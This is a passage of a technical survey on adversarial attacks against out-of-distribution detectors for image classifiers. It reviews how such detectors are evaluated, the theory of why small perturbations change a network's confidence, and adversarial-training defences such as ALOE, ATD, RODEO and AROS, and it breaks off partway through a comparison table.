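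### Attacks aimed only at the classifier

Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors on images altered to fool the classifier. They counted the altered images as the ones to flag, so a high AUROC means the detector tells them apart from normal images. Besides PGD and FGSM, they used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The table gives AUROC in percent for five of the detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 for PGD and FGSM.

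| Score | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.95 | 52.9 | 49.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.2 | 73.3 | 65.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.7 | 68.4 | 58.1 |
| MSP | 4.1 | 70.5 | 60.8 |
| Energy | 0.1 | 74.4 | 63.8 |

The Mahalanobis distance scored 49.2% against DeepFool, which fooled the classifier on every image, so the detector did no better than guessing. Its near-perfect result in the first column therefore doesn't show that it is robust to attacks in general. PGD keeps raising the classifier's loss long after the label has changed, which probably drives the features far from every class mean. DeepFool stops soon after the label changes and leaves the features close to normal.

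The same overshoot probably explains the scores near zero. PGD makes the classifier extremely confident in a wrong label, so energy and the MSP rank the altered images as more normal than real ones. A single attack that targets neither score can therefore make a distance score look perfect and a confidence score look useless.

When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the Mahalanobis distance directly on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 13.6% with only ID images altered and 0.0% with both ID and OOD images altered. They used a vision transformer, so these results are not strictly comparable with the 99.95% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Lorenz and colleagues found 84.5% against PGD on the classifier, still far above 13.6%. The two tests also differ in that Lorenz and colleagues want the detector to flag an altered ID image, while Azizmalayeri and colleagues want it to accept one. A distance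 that rises sharply on every altered image would therefore do well in Lorenz and colleagues' test and badly in the other.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also compared the two attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network, keeping everything else the same. The network was trained with OSAD, a method that trains on attacked ID images and adds layers meant to remove the perturbation. OSAD's developers had evaluated it by attacking the classifier. The table shows the effect of each attack when it altered only ID images.

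| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 41.9% | 81.3% |
| Detector | 77.7% | 54.4% |

Without an attack, OSAD's AUROC with the same score was 82.7%. The attack on the classifier lowered it by little more than one point, to 81.3%, while the attack on the detector lowered it by 28 points. Each attack mainly damaged the component it targeted. A paper that reported only the 81.3% would make the detector look robust, even though it was close to guessing under a direct attack.

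The October 2026 paper *TriScore* reports both adaptive and non-adaptive tests of its own detector. TriScore combines a version of energy with an estimate of how close the image is to a class boundary and a measure of how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. Its main robustness results come from ten attacks on the classifier, most of them with a budget of 4/255. These tests are non-adaptive, because none of the attacks took the detector into account. TriScore had the best average AUROC of 16 detectors on all four ImageNet networks, but it was only between 62% and 72%.

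In an appendix, the attacker has full knowledge of TriScore. At each of 40 steps, the attack combines a gradient that pushes the classifier toward a wrong label with one that lowers the anomaly score. The next table shows the share of ImageNet images that were both mislabelled and undetected, with the threshold set to flag 5% of normal images.

| Network | Attack on the classifier only | Best adaptive attack |
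|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Swin-T looks the safest of the four networks under the non-adaptive attack but is the most vulnerable under the adaptive one, so non-adaptive results don't rank networks reliably. The paper limits its claims to the non-adaptive setting and states that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it. At least 99% of the same altered images also evaded energy, the maximum logit, the MSP and GEN, which the attack had not targeted.

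Success also depended on how the attacker weighted the two aims. The attack succeeded most often when the detector's gradient had a quarter or half the weight of the classifier's. With four times the weight, success fell to between 15% and 24%, probably because the attack hid the image from the detector without changing its label. A researcher who tried only that setting could have concluded that the detector was much more robust than it was.

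Classifier-only tests are still useful because many attackers won't know that a detector exists. Lorenz and colleagues recommend at least this kind of test for every new post-hoc detector, and they don't regard defence against adaptive attacks as the ultimate goal of OOD detection. Their position is reasonable if the main danger is an unfamiliar scan or a strange object on the road. But a classifier-only test is a weak basis for trusting a detector meant to stop deliberate deception, because attackers then have reason to study the detector.

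### Checking a claim of robustness

Lorenz and colleagues propose evaluating detectors in levels, starting with strong standard attacks, moving on to larger datasets and attempts to bypass the defence, and ending with fully adaptive attacks. Their proposal and the results above suggest the following checks.

1. The attack should run for enough steps. A useful test is to double the number of steps and see whether AUROC falls further. The steps should add up to at least twice the budget, so that no pixel value gets stuck on the wrong side of its range. Several random starts are better than one, with the worst result for each image counting. FGSM alone is too weak.

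2. The results should cover several budgets. The MSP in the test by Stoica and colleagues would look mediocre at 2/255 and useless at 8/255. The paper should also state the image size at which the attacker makes the changes.

3. There should be separate results for unaltered inputs, attacked ID inputs, attacked OOD inputs and both together. Results for one side can conceal a failure on the other, as they would for the Mahalanobis distance. A user with a fixed threshold also needs the rates of misses and false alarms at that threshold.

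4. The attack should target the complete detector. If the detector adds random noise, the attacker should average the gradient over many draws of that noise. If one of its steps has no usable gradient, the attacker should replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The adaptive attack on TriScore did something similar by treating one awkward quantity as a constant. If the attacker has two aims, the researchers should try several weights and report the most damaging.

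5. The tests should include more than one small network and enough attacked images. A result on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 may not hold for ImageNet, and an AUROC from 32 attacked images has a large sampling error.

6. Researchers should look for masked gradients, which give the attacker no useful direction even though harmful changes exist. The five-level detector is an extreme case. If it rounds a finer score to whole numbers, its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD achieves nothing, but an attacker can simply target the finer score. It is suspicious if FGSM does more damage than PGD with many steps, or if a larger budget does no more damage than a smaller one. It is also suspicious if an attack computed on a different network works better than a direct one. Azizmalayeri and colleagues checked for this by transferring FGSM perturbations from seven other detectors to their own. Finally,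 an attacker with an unlimited budget can turn any outlier into an exact copy of an ID image, so an attack that still fails at very large budgets is almost certainly broken.

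## Why small perturbations change confidence so much

A change of 8/255 is small for one pixel value, but an image has thousands of values, and an attacker chooses the direction of every change. If the score is linear, simple arithmetic gives their exact effect on it. Deep networks are not linear, and researchers have only partly explained why training leaves them so sensitive.

### Many small changes that add up

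Suppose a classifier with two classes computes the gap between its logits as a weighted sum of the pixel values:

g(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

Its confidence in the first class is 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). An attacker who wants to raise g increases every pixel value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every one that has a negative weight by ε. As Goodfellow and colleagues showed, this raises g by

ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|

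which is the most that the budget allows. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If the mean absolute weight is 0.02, a budget of 8/255 moves the gap by 8/255 × 0.02 × 3,072 = 1.93. An outlier with a gap of 0 then goes from 50% confidence to 87%.

The same attack can lower the confidence on an ID image. At 95% confidence, the image has a gap of 2.94, which the attacker can reduce to 1.02, giving a confidence of 73%. Before the attack, the detector correctly ranked the ID image (95%) above the outlier (50%). After both images are attacked, it ranks the outlier (87%) above the ID image (73%).

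Random noise of the same size barely changes confidence, because most of its effects cancel. If every value rises or falls by 8/255 at random and all the weights have the same size, the gap typically moves by about 0.035, which takes confidence on the outlier from 50% to 51%. Training on random noise therefore gives little protection. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a digit classifier trained this way still mislabelled 86.2% of images altered by FGSM, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary classifier.

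In a deep network, the gradient of the score takes the place of the weights, to a first approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the damage to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Networks usually start with smaller weights when each neuron has more inputs. For d inputs, the typical weight has size 1/√d, so the sizes of all d weights add up to a total that grows only as √d. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so the same budget would move the score about 7 times as far. They proved this for most common architectures before training. They also measured the effect after training, but strong regularisation weakened it and eventually removed it.

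With 3,072 inputs, 1/√d is 0.018, so a weight of 0.02 is realistic for an untrained network. But a budget of 1/255 would move the example's gap by only 0.24, so the trained detectors that collapsed at that budget must be much more sensitive to input changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training past the point of lowest training loss could still improve accuracy but made networks far more vulnerable. They also measured larger gradients on test images than on training images, and suggest that a network may again behave as it did before training when inputs are far from the training set. If so, outliers should be affected even more, but that is conjecture.

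*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. A network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, consists of many linear pieces. The paper found that the path from an image to its FGSM-altered version crosses more of these pieces than a path in a random direction, which refutes the assumption that the two images lie on the same piece. Many small effects can still add up, however, if the slope stays similar from one piece to the next. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched the damage they measured.

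The arithmetic may also explain why attacks on enlarged images do so much more harm than attacks on the originals. An attacker limited to the original image has to change whole blocks of enlarged pixels together, so the effects of gradients with opposite signs within a block cancel. An attacker with access to the enlarged copy can change each pixel according to the sign of its own gradient.

### What training leaves undetermined

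The cross-entropy loss on a correctly labelled image keeps falling as its logit gap widens, so training tends to widen the gaps. The loss depends only on the logits at the training images, so it does not keep the logits flat around an input that the network has never seen.

This account fits the finding in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) that perturbation lowers confidence more on outliers than on in-distribution images, a difference PRO relies on. Ordinary training seems to keep confidence high around the images it covers. To hide an outlier, an attacker has to raise the network's confidence on it, and the finding doesn't establish how easy that is.

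Outlier exposure trains the network to have low confidence on each sampled outlier, but not on the inputs around it. In the two-class example, an outlier with a gap of 0 gets 50% for each class. The exposure loss is then at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so that outlier no longer affects training, but a change of 8/255 raises the confidence to 87%. Confidence is also most sensitive at 50%, where a small change in the gap moves it about five times as much as at 95%.

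Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) tested this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, using noise images as the training outliers. They then searched around new noise images for points where the classifier was confident. The table shows mean confidence and AUROC, both in percent, for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Test images | Ordinary training, confidence | AUROC | Trained on noise, confidence | AUROC |
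|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5 | 82.7 | 10.0 | 100 |
| Attacked noise | 100 | 3.5 | 98.5 | 3.2 |

Training on noise completely solved the original problem but did nothing against the attack. The attack's budget was 0.3, almost ten times 8/255, but the altered images still showed only noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the same failure after a single gradient step, in a digit classifier they had trained to make no errors on noise.

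The failure isn't inevitable. When Hein and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on noise, its confidence on attacked noise was 10.2% and its AUROC was 99.8%. The network uses the same weights for every image, so training at one point can also flatten the confidence around it, although the loss doesn't require this.

### High-dimensional geometry

Some theorems suggest that adversarial examples are unavoidable when inputs have many dimensions. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills half of the space. If a class of images were spread smoothly over the space of possible images, most of its members would therefore lie near a point that the classifier labels differently. Whether this result applies to real images depends on how they are distributed.

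Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested that assumption on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. Each class occupied a tiny fraction of the input space, and that fraction shrank at least exponentially as the resolution rose. With the values they measured, one of the main theorems gives a negative lower bound on the probability that an adversarial example exists, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative.

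Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked 192 trained networks and found that higher resolution made attacks easier. Fooling a classifier built on CLIP on 90% of seed images took a typical change per pixel value of about a third of an 8-bit step at 64 by 64 pixels, but only about a tenth of a step at 400 by 400. The trend is well supported, but they leave open whether geometry or network design causes it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that the geometric mechanism is probably not a full explanation.

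In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a newer hypothesis that every input, including any outlier, lies close to a region that the network confidently assigns to each class. They started from random noise and changed each image until a CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class more than 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real images of a class varied in only 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, as the hypothesis predicts.

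The hypothesis is plausible, but a correlation across 18 networks doesn't establish the cause. A region can extend in nearly every direction and still have little volume. The high count may also partly reflect the noise the search started from. In Salvatore and colleagues' simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to a confident region falls from about 500 to 50 as the region gains dimensions, but a budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of at most 3. The model gets the direction of the effect right but doesn't account for changes as small as those in real attacks.

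### High confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also proved a theorem about ReLU networks, which people sometimes cite as the reason for these attacks. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within region l its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ

Suppose no Vˡ has two identical rows, so that no two logits have the same slope in any region. Then for almost every input x, multiplying x by a large enough α brings the confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100%.

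The proof follows the points αx along a straight line from the origin as α increases. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the line eventually enters one and never leaves it. There, the logits change at constant rates, and for almost every x one of them has the highest rate. Its lead over the others grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 100%. The result covers convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, as well as average and max pooling. Dividing the logits by a fixed high temperature means that α must be larger to reach the same confidence, but the confidence still approaches 100%.

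The theorem concerns inputs far from the training data. For noise images and an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor α needed for 99.9% confidence was 8.1, which would turn a pixel value of 100 into 810. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise that value only to 108. Hein and colleagues also note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a limited range, but clipping the scaled noise back into that range still gave confidences above 95% in 99.9% of cases.

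The theorem and the attacks both involve linear behaviour, but neither implies the other. The theorem does not limit how fast confidence changes near an image, so a network's confidence could be almost constant around every photograph and still approach certainty far away. Lowering the network's confidence far from the images would not by itself stop small perturbations from raising its confidence on an outlier.

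### When an attack on the classifier makes an image look normal

Energy and the MSP have near-zero AUROCs under PGD on the classifier because of the loss that the attack usually maximises, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to each wrong class's logit is that class's probability, so the attack pushes hardest on the logit of the most probable wrong class.

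Suppose a dog image has logits of (4, 1, 0) for dog, cat and frog. The probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the attack initially raises the cat logit almost three times as strongly as the frog logit. This makes cat more likely, so its logit receives a larger share of the next push. If the attack continues past the change of label and ends at (0, 5, 0), the classifier is 98.7% confident in "cat" and the energy has fallen from −4.07 to −5.01, so the altered image looks more normal than the original by both scores.

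In Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, with a perturbation budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), mean confidence was 94.9% on unaltered images and 100% to three digits on attacked ones. The AUROC for telling them apart was 3.4%. A much smaller budget can also defeat detection. Chen and colleagues, who developed ALOE, used thresholds that flag 5% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images and found that the MSP flagged only 0.06% of images altered by up to 1/255 to fool the classifier. CIFAR-100 has many similar classes, so unaltered images often get moderate confidence, which probably makes a highly confident mistake hard to distinguish from a normal prediction.

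### Feature distances have gradients too

A detector based on feature distances doesn't use the classifier's final confidence, so the attack just described may not fool it. But each feature is a differentiable function of the pixels, and so is the distance computed from it. For the Mahalanobis distance to class k, the gradient with respect to the features h is

∂d_k/∂h = 2C⁻¹(h − μ_k)

and the network's ordinary backward pass converts this into a gradient for every pixel. The attacker can then run PGD as before. The matrix C⁻¹ even makes false alarms cheaper in some directions, because a small shift in a feature that seldom varies can make an ID image look very unusual.

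An older attack targets the features themselves. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes work by Sabour and others, in which the attacker picks a source image, a target image and a layer of the network, then looks for a small change to the source that makes its features at that layer resemble the target's. When Sabour's group converted the altered features back into a picture, the picture looked like the target. If the source is an outlier and the target an ordinary ID image, a close enough match would defeat any distance score that uses only that layer, whether it compares the features with class means or with nearest neighbours.

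Subtracting a background distance from the Mahalanobis distance doesn't remove the gradient either. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, a small change to an airplane image lowered its relative Mahalanobis score from about 300, typical of outliers, to about −50, well within the normal range.

### Robust detection and robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that being able to reject a suspicious image without working out what it shows gives a detector only a limited advantage over a classifier. Many researchers have assumed that this ability makes detecting attacked images easier than classifying them.

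The proof concerns a classifier that may also reject its input. It counts as robust on a labelled image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use its label.
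3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any other accepted input the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label. A detector that withstands perturbations of 8/255 therefore yields a classifier that withstands perturbations of 4/255, with at least the same robust accuracy.

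The search makes this classifier impractical, because a budget of 4/255 allows up to nine settings for each of 3,072 pixel values, or about 10²⁹³¹ images. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting every input within ε/2 of another that the classifier labels differently. That detector needs a similar search, and it may reject ordinary images on which the classifier was not robust.

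The reduction is mainly useful for checking claims. The classifier it produces is inefficient but uses no extra training data, and current evidence suggests that robustness is limited by data more than by computing time. An implausibly good classifier is therefore a reason to doubt the detector. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One was the 2018 Mahalanobis detector, whose reported results against attacks correspond to a robust accuracy of at least 81% at 20/255. This implies a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, where the best real one reached 59%.

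The theorem applies more narrowly to OOD detection. Its definition covers only labelled ID images, so a detector could satisfy it and still accept every altered outlier. The definition also allows the detector to reject a slightly altered image of a dog, which most work on robust OOD detection counts as a false alarm. A detector might reliably separate animals from house numbers under attack while the classifier behind it confuses cats with dogs, and the theorem doesn't turn such a detector into a robust classifier of animals.

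A detector that must correctly label attacked inputs from both groups faces a similar difficulty, because it is itself a robust classifier with two labels, ID and OOD. If it could also answer "unsure", Tramèr's construction would apply to those two labels, and the extra answer would at most double the perturbation budget it could withstand. Tramèr's check also needs the error rates at a particular threshold, so he left out detectors evaluated only by the area under the ROC curve, which gives no useful bound on robust error.

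### Average error and worst-case error

Clean AUROC averages over pairs of sampled inputs. An attack with budget ε replaces each score in a pair by the worst one nearby, so, leaving ties aside,

robust AUROC = P(min S(x_out + δ) > max S(x_in + δ))

where the minimum and maximum run over all permitted changes δ. Chen and colleagues make the same replacement in the detector's error rate. Since δ = 0 is always permitted, clean AUROC is an upper limit for robust AUROC, but it sets no lower limit above zero.

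A detector that again gives every ID image a score of 0.1 and every outlier 0.9 has a clean AUROC of 100%. If the budget lets an attacker move any score by 0.3, the attacker can raise the ID scores to 0.4 and lower the outlier scores to 0.6, and robust AUROC is still 100%. If the attacker can move scores by 0.5, the ID scores rise to 0.6 and the outlier scores fall to 0.4, and robust AUROC is 0%. Robust AUROC depends on how far apart the scores are compared with how far an attacker can move them, and clean AUROC doesn't measure either distance.

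A larger test set doesn't help, because more samples only make the average more precise. If one in a million altered versions of each outlier scored as normal, a researcher who tried ten random alterations of each of 10,000 outliers would probably find no failures, since the expected number is 0.1. An attacker who can follow the gradient to such a version of each outlier would get all 10,000 past the detector.

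Even the ranking of two detectors can change, as it did for plain and relative Mahalanobis distance at a budget of 1/255.

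## Training a detector to withstand attack

Plain outlier exposure fails under attack because it lowers a classifier's confidence on each training outlier but not on slightly altered versions of it. Adversarial training instead trains the classifier on the altered versions. Researchers have applied it to ID images, outliers, or both, and this choice largely determines which attacks a detector can withstand.

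### A minimum over weights, a maximum over perturbations

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss. Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

minimise over θ: mean over (x, y) of max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} loss(x + δ, y; θ)

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, so each training step first uses PGD to search for a δ that raises the loss. An ordinary gradient step then changes the weights to lower the loss on x + δ. Because the weights keep changing, each image needs a new search every time it comes up.

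In the previous section's two-class example, an outlier with equal logits no longer affected training, although an attack could raise the classifier's confidence on it to 87%. Training on the altered outlier does change the weights, because its loss is 1.10, above the minimum of 0.69. The maximum effect of an attack is ε Σ|wᵢ|, so the training step shrinks the weights, which weakens every later attack. Smaller weights also lower the classifier's confidence on ID images, which is one reason robust detectors often do worse on unaltered inputs.

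### Attacking only ID images

Standard adversarial training perturbs only labelled ID images. Its loss has no term for the network's confidence near outliers, so the network isn't trained to resist attacks that raise that confidence.

This training only partly protects even ID inputs, because the loss rewards a correct label, while a detector needs high confidence. If an attack lowers the probability of "dog" from 95% to 40% and no other class exceeds 40%, the label is still right, but an MSP detector would probably flag the image as an outlier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way at 8/255. The MSP's AUROC fell from 73.5% to 46.2% when they attacked ID images and to 44.2% when they attacked outliers, so the detector was about equally vulnerable to both attacks.

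Chen and colleagues compared three choices of what to alter during training. The table shows CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for the MSP when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution test inputs are attacked with a budget of 1/255. FPR95 is calculated with in-distribution inputs as the positive class.

| Training | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | FPR95, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked ID images, no outliers | 87.2 | 66.7 | 98.4 |
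| Attacked ID images, unaltered outliers | 97.8 | 78.4 | 88.9 |
| Attacked ID images, attacked outliers | 98.3 | 91.3 | 54.0 |

Attacking the outliers as well had little effect on the clean result, but it raised the AUROC under attack by 13 points.

### ATOM and mined outliers

ATOM, from the group that developed ALOE, attacks only the outliers. It searches a large outlier collection for images with low anomaly scores and trains on attacked versions of them, as Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) describe in *RODEO*, a paper about a later defence. An outlier that the network already rejects adds little to the loss, so this selection focuses training on the outliers most likely to get past the detector.

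ATOM's original tests also altered only outliers. A detector can pass such a test and still reject almost any ID image that an attacker has changed.

### ALOE and RATIO

ALOE, which stands for adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure, is the version in the last row of the table. Its objective is

minimise over θ: mean over ID images of max_δ [−log p_y(x + δ)] + λ × mean over outliers of max_δ [H(U; p(x′ + δ))]

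In the ID term, PGD lowers the probability of the correct class y, and the weight update raises it again. The outlier term uses the same loss H as ordinary outlier exposure. PGD raises this loss by making the classifier favour some classes over others, and the weight update pushes the probabilities back towards uniform. Both PGD searches use the same budget ε, and λ is again 0.5.

The attack on ID images differs slightly between training and testing. In training, PGD makes the correct label unlikely and may make the classifier very confident in a wrong one. In testing, the attack makes the class probabilities as even as possible to cause a false alarm. Both attacks lower the probability of the correct class, so training against the first should help against the second, though it doesn't target the second directly.

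Chen and colleagues trained a DenseNet on batches of 64 in-distribution images and 128 outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Adding ODIN's temperature scaling and input perturbation after training raised the AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 from 91.3% to 92.7% and lowered FPR95 from 54.0% to 41.6%. ALOE did much better on German traffic signs, with an AUROC under attack of 99.0%, and missed only 0.7% of altered outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of altered signs. It did worse on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 61.2% and an FPR95 of 92.0%.

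RATIO has the same objective as ALOE but limits the perturbation's ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a CIFAR image, whose values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5 to a single value or of about 2.3/255 to all 3,072 values. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can reach an ℓ₂ norm of 1.74. Training under one limit therefore doesn't cover every perturbation that the other allows.

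### The retests at 8/255

ALOE's main results use a budget of 1/255. An appendix to the paper shows its CIFAR-10 AUROC falling to 83.3% at 2/255 and 75.5% at 4/255, where FPR95 is 82.5%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues raised the budget to 8/255 and retrained ALOE to match, so its results can't be explained by training on a smaller budget. They also attacked both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs to ATOM. The table gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight outlier datasets. The last row is their own detector, ATD.

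| Detector | Unaltered | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| ALOE with unaltered outliers, MSP | 78.0 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 28.5 |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

ATOM failed mostly on attacked in-distribution inputs, which its developers had not tested, but at a perturbation size of 8/255 it also did worse than random guessing on attacked outliers. ALOE stayed above 50% when the attack altered only in-distribution inputs or only outliers, but fell well below 50% when it altered both.

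Attacking the training outliers helped ALOE greatly at 1/255 but made almost no difference at 8/255 when both groups were attacked. A classifier trained without outliers did better than ALOE in that setting, with an AUROC of 41.5%. It combined helper-based adversarial training (HAT), a variant of adversarial training that loses less accuracy, with OpenMax, a score that recalibrates the logits using a fitted model of each class. Its AUROC is still worse than guessing, but the result suggests that feature quality matters as much as exposure to attacked outliers.

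### ATD: a discriminator on robust features

ATD, the adversarially trained discriminator, starts from a network already trained with HAT and removes its last layer. The remaining network, f, turns images into features that are fairly hard to disturb. A second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a set of features comes from an ID image. A third network, the generator G, turns random inputs z into artificial features that should fool the discriminator. The discriminator learns to maximise

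mean of min_δ log D(f(x + δ)) over ID images + α × mean of min_δ log(1 − D(f(x′ + δ))) over real outliers + (1 − α) × mean of log(1 − D(G(z)))

The generator is trained to lower the last term. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set α to 0.5, took their real outliers from Food-101, a set of food photographs, and used SVHN to choose the best discriminator during training. They attacked the ID images and the real outliers but not the generated features, which are already made to fool the discriminator.

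ATD needs the robust features that the HAT network provides. Replacing that network with an ordinary one reduced the AUROC under attack on both groups from 69.3% to 2.9%. Keeping the HAT network but training the discriminator on unaltered data reduced it to 51.1%, and generating whole images instead of features reduced it to 56.0%.

In these tests, ATD was attacked with 100 steps of PGD and ALOE with only 10, so the comparison isn't biased in ATD's favour. Perturbations copied from attacks on seven other detectors harmed ATD less than direct attacks did, which is some evidence against masked gradients. The average over outlier datasets is more concerning because it includes handwritten digits and other images very unlike those in CIFAR-10. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) tested ATD on CIFAR-100 alone and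 reported an AUROC of 82.0% on unaltered images and 37.1% under attack.

### RODEO: generating outliers near the training data

The choice of training outliers matters even more under attack. Mirzaei and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which ID inputs, training outliers and test outliers are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose ID inputs centre on 0 and test outliers on 4, and an attacker can move any input by 0.5. If the training outliers also centre on 4, the best boundary is at 2, and under attack the detector misclassifies 7% of ID inputs and 7% of test outliers. If the training outliers centre on 8, the boundary moves to 4. The attacked detector then raises almost no false alarms but misses 69% of the test outliers.

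Mirzaei and colleagues therefore generate outliers that stay close to the ID images, in four steps:

1. Look up words close in meaning to each ID label, such as "nail" for "screw", and add negative descriptions such as "broken screw". Discard words too similar to the label itself.
2. Add noise to an ID image, and let a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, restore it. At every step, use CLIP to steer the result towards one of the new descriptions.
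3. Discard results that CLIP still matches too closely with the original label.
4. Train a classifier with one extra class for these images, using ten steps of PGD on both groups. The output for the extra class is the anomaly score.

The finished RODEO detector was attacked with 1,000 steps of PGD from ten random starts, altering both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its AUROC was 93.2% on unaltered images and 69.5% under attack, almost the same as ATD's 94.3% and 69.1%. RODEO's advantage was clearer on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC under attack was 64.7%, compared with 54.8% for ATD. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, gave nearly the same results. The same table lists ATOM at 24.4% and ALOE at 5.0% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, almost the reverse of what Azizmalayeri and colleagues found. The values for unaltered images are also nearly reversed,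 so someone probably swapped the two entries.

Another experiment replaced only the outliers in RODEO. Each test treated one kind of image as normal. The table gives AUROC in percent, before and after an attack of 8/255 on the first two datasets and 2/255 on the higher-resolution ones.

| Normal data | Gaussian noise as outliers | ImageNet as outliers | RODEO's outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.4 → 15.2 | 87.3 → 69.3 | 87.4 → 70.2 |
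| Handwritten digits | 60.1 → 11.6 | 90.0 → 42.8 | 99.4 → 94.6 |
| Head CT scans | 59.0 → 0.5 | 61.8 → 1.3 | 87.3 → 68.6 |
| Manufactured products | 41.9 → 0.0 | 64.6 → 0.0 | 61.5 → 14.9 |

Generating outliers barely helps on CIFAR-10, where ordinary photographs already resemble the normal data, but helps much more on CT scans, which photographs don't resemble. On manufactured products, even RODEO does much worse than guessing under attack, perhaps because a description like "broken screw" isn't enough to generate realistic small defects.

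### AROS: features that return to a stable point

AROS, Mirzaei and Mathis's detector, needs no outlier images. It adversarially trains a classifier on ID images and removes the last layer, much as ATD does. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features and draws artificial outliers from regions where the density is low. Two further layers learn to separate real features from artificial ones.

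One of these layers is a neural ordinary differential equation. It treats the features z as the state of a system that changes over time according to

dz/dt = h(z)

where h is a small trained network. A point z* is an equilibrium if h(z*) = 0, and it is asymptotically stable in Lyapunov's sense if states that start close enough stay nearby and eventually return to it. In the simplest case, h(z) = −(z − z*), the distance from z* shrinks by a factor of e⁻ᵗ. AROS runs the system until t = 5, by which time a displacement of 0.5 would have shrunk to about 0.003. If attacks displace the features only a little, the system should undo most of the damage.

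Besides the usual classification loss, training penalises large values of h at the training features, which makes those features approximate equilibria. Two more terms promote stability by acting on the matrix of h's derivatives. They encourage every diagonal entry to be negative and larger in magnitude than the other entries in its row combined. For example, the matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (0.5, −2) satisfies this condition. Its eigenvalues are about −3.4 and −1.6, and because both are negative, small displacements die away. The final layer has orthogonal weights, which are meant to keep the equilibria of ID inputs and outliers far apart.

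The next table shows Mirzaei and Mathis's comparison of the defences, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. The attack altered images from both datasets by up to 8/255 over 1,000 steps. Values are percentages before and after the attack. Mirzaei and Mathis don't specify which form of FPR95 they use.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 94.2 → 1.6 | 24.0 → 96.4 |
| ALOE | 78.8 → 16.1 | 38.6 → 89.2 |
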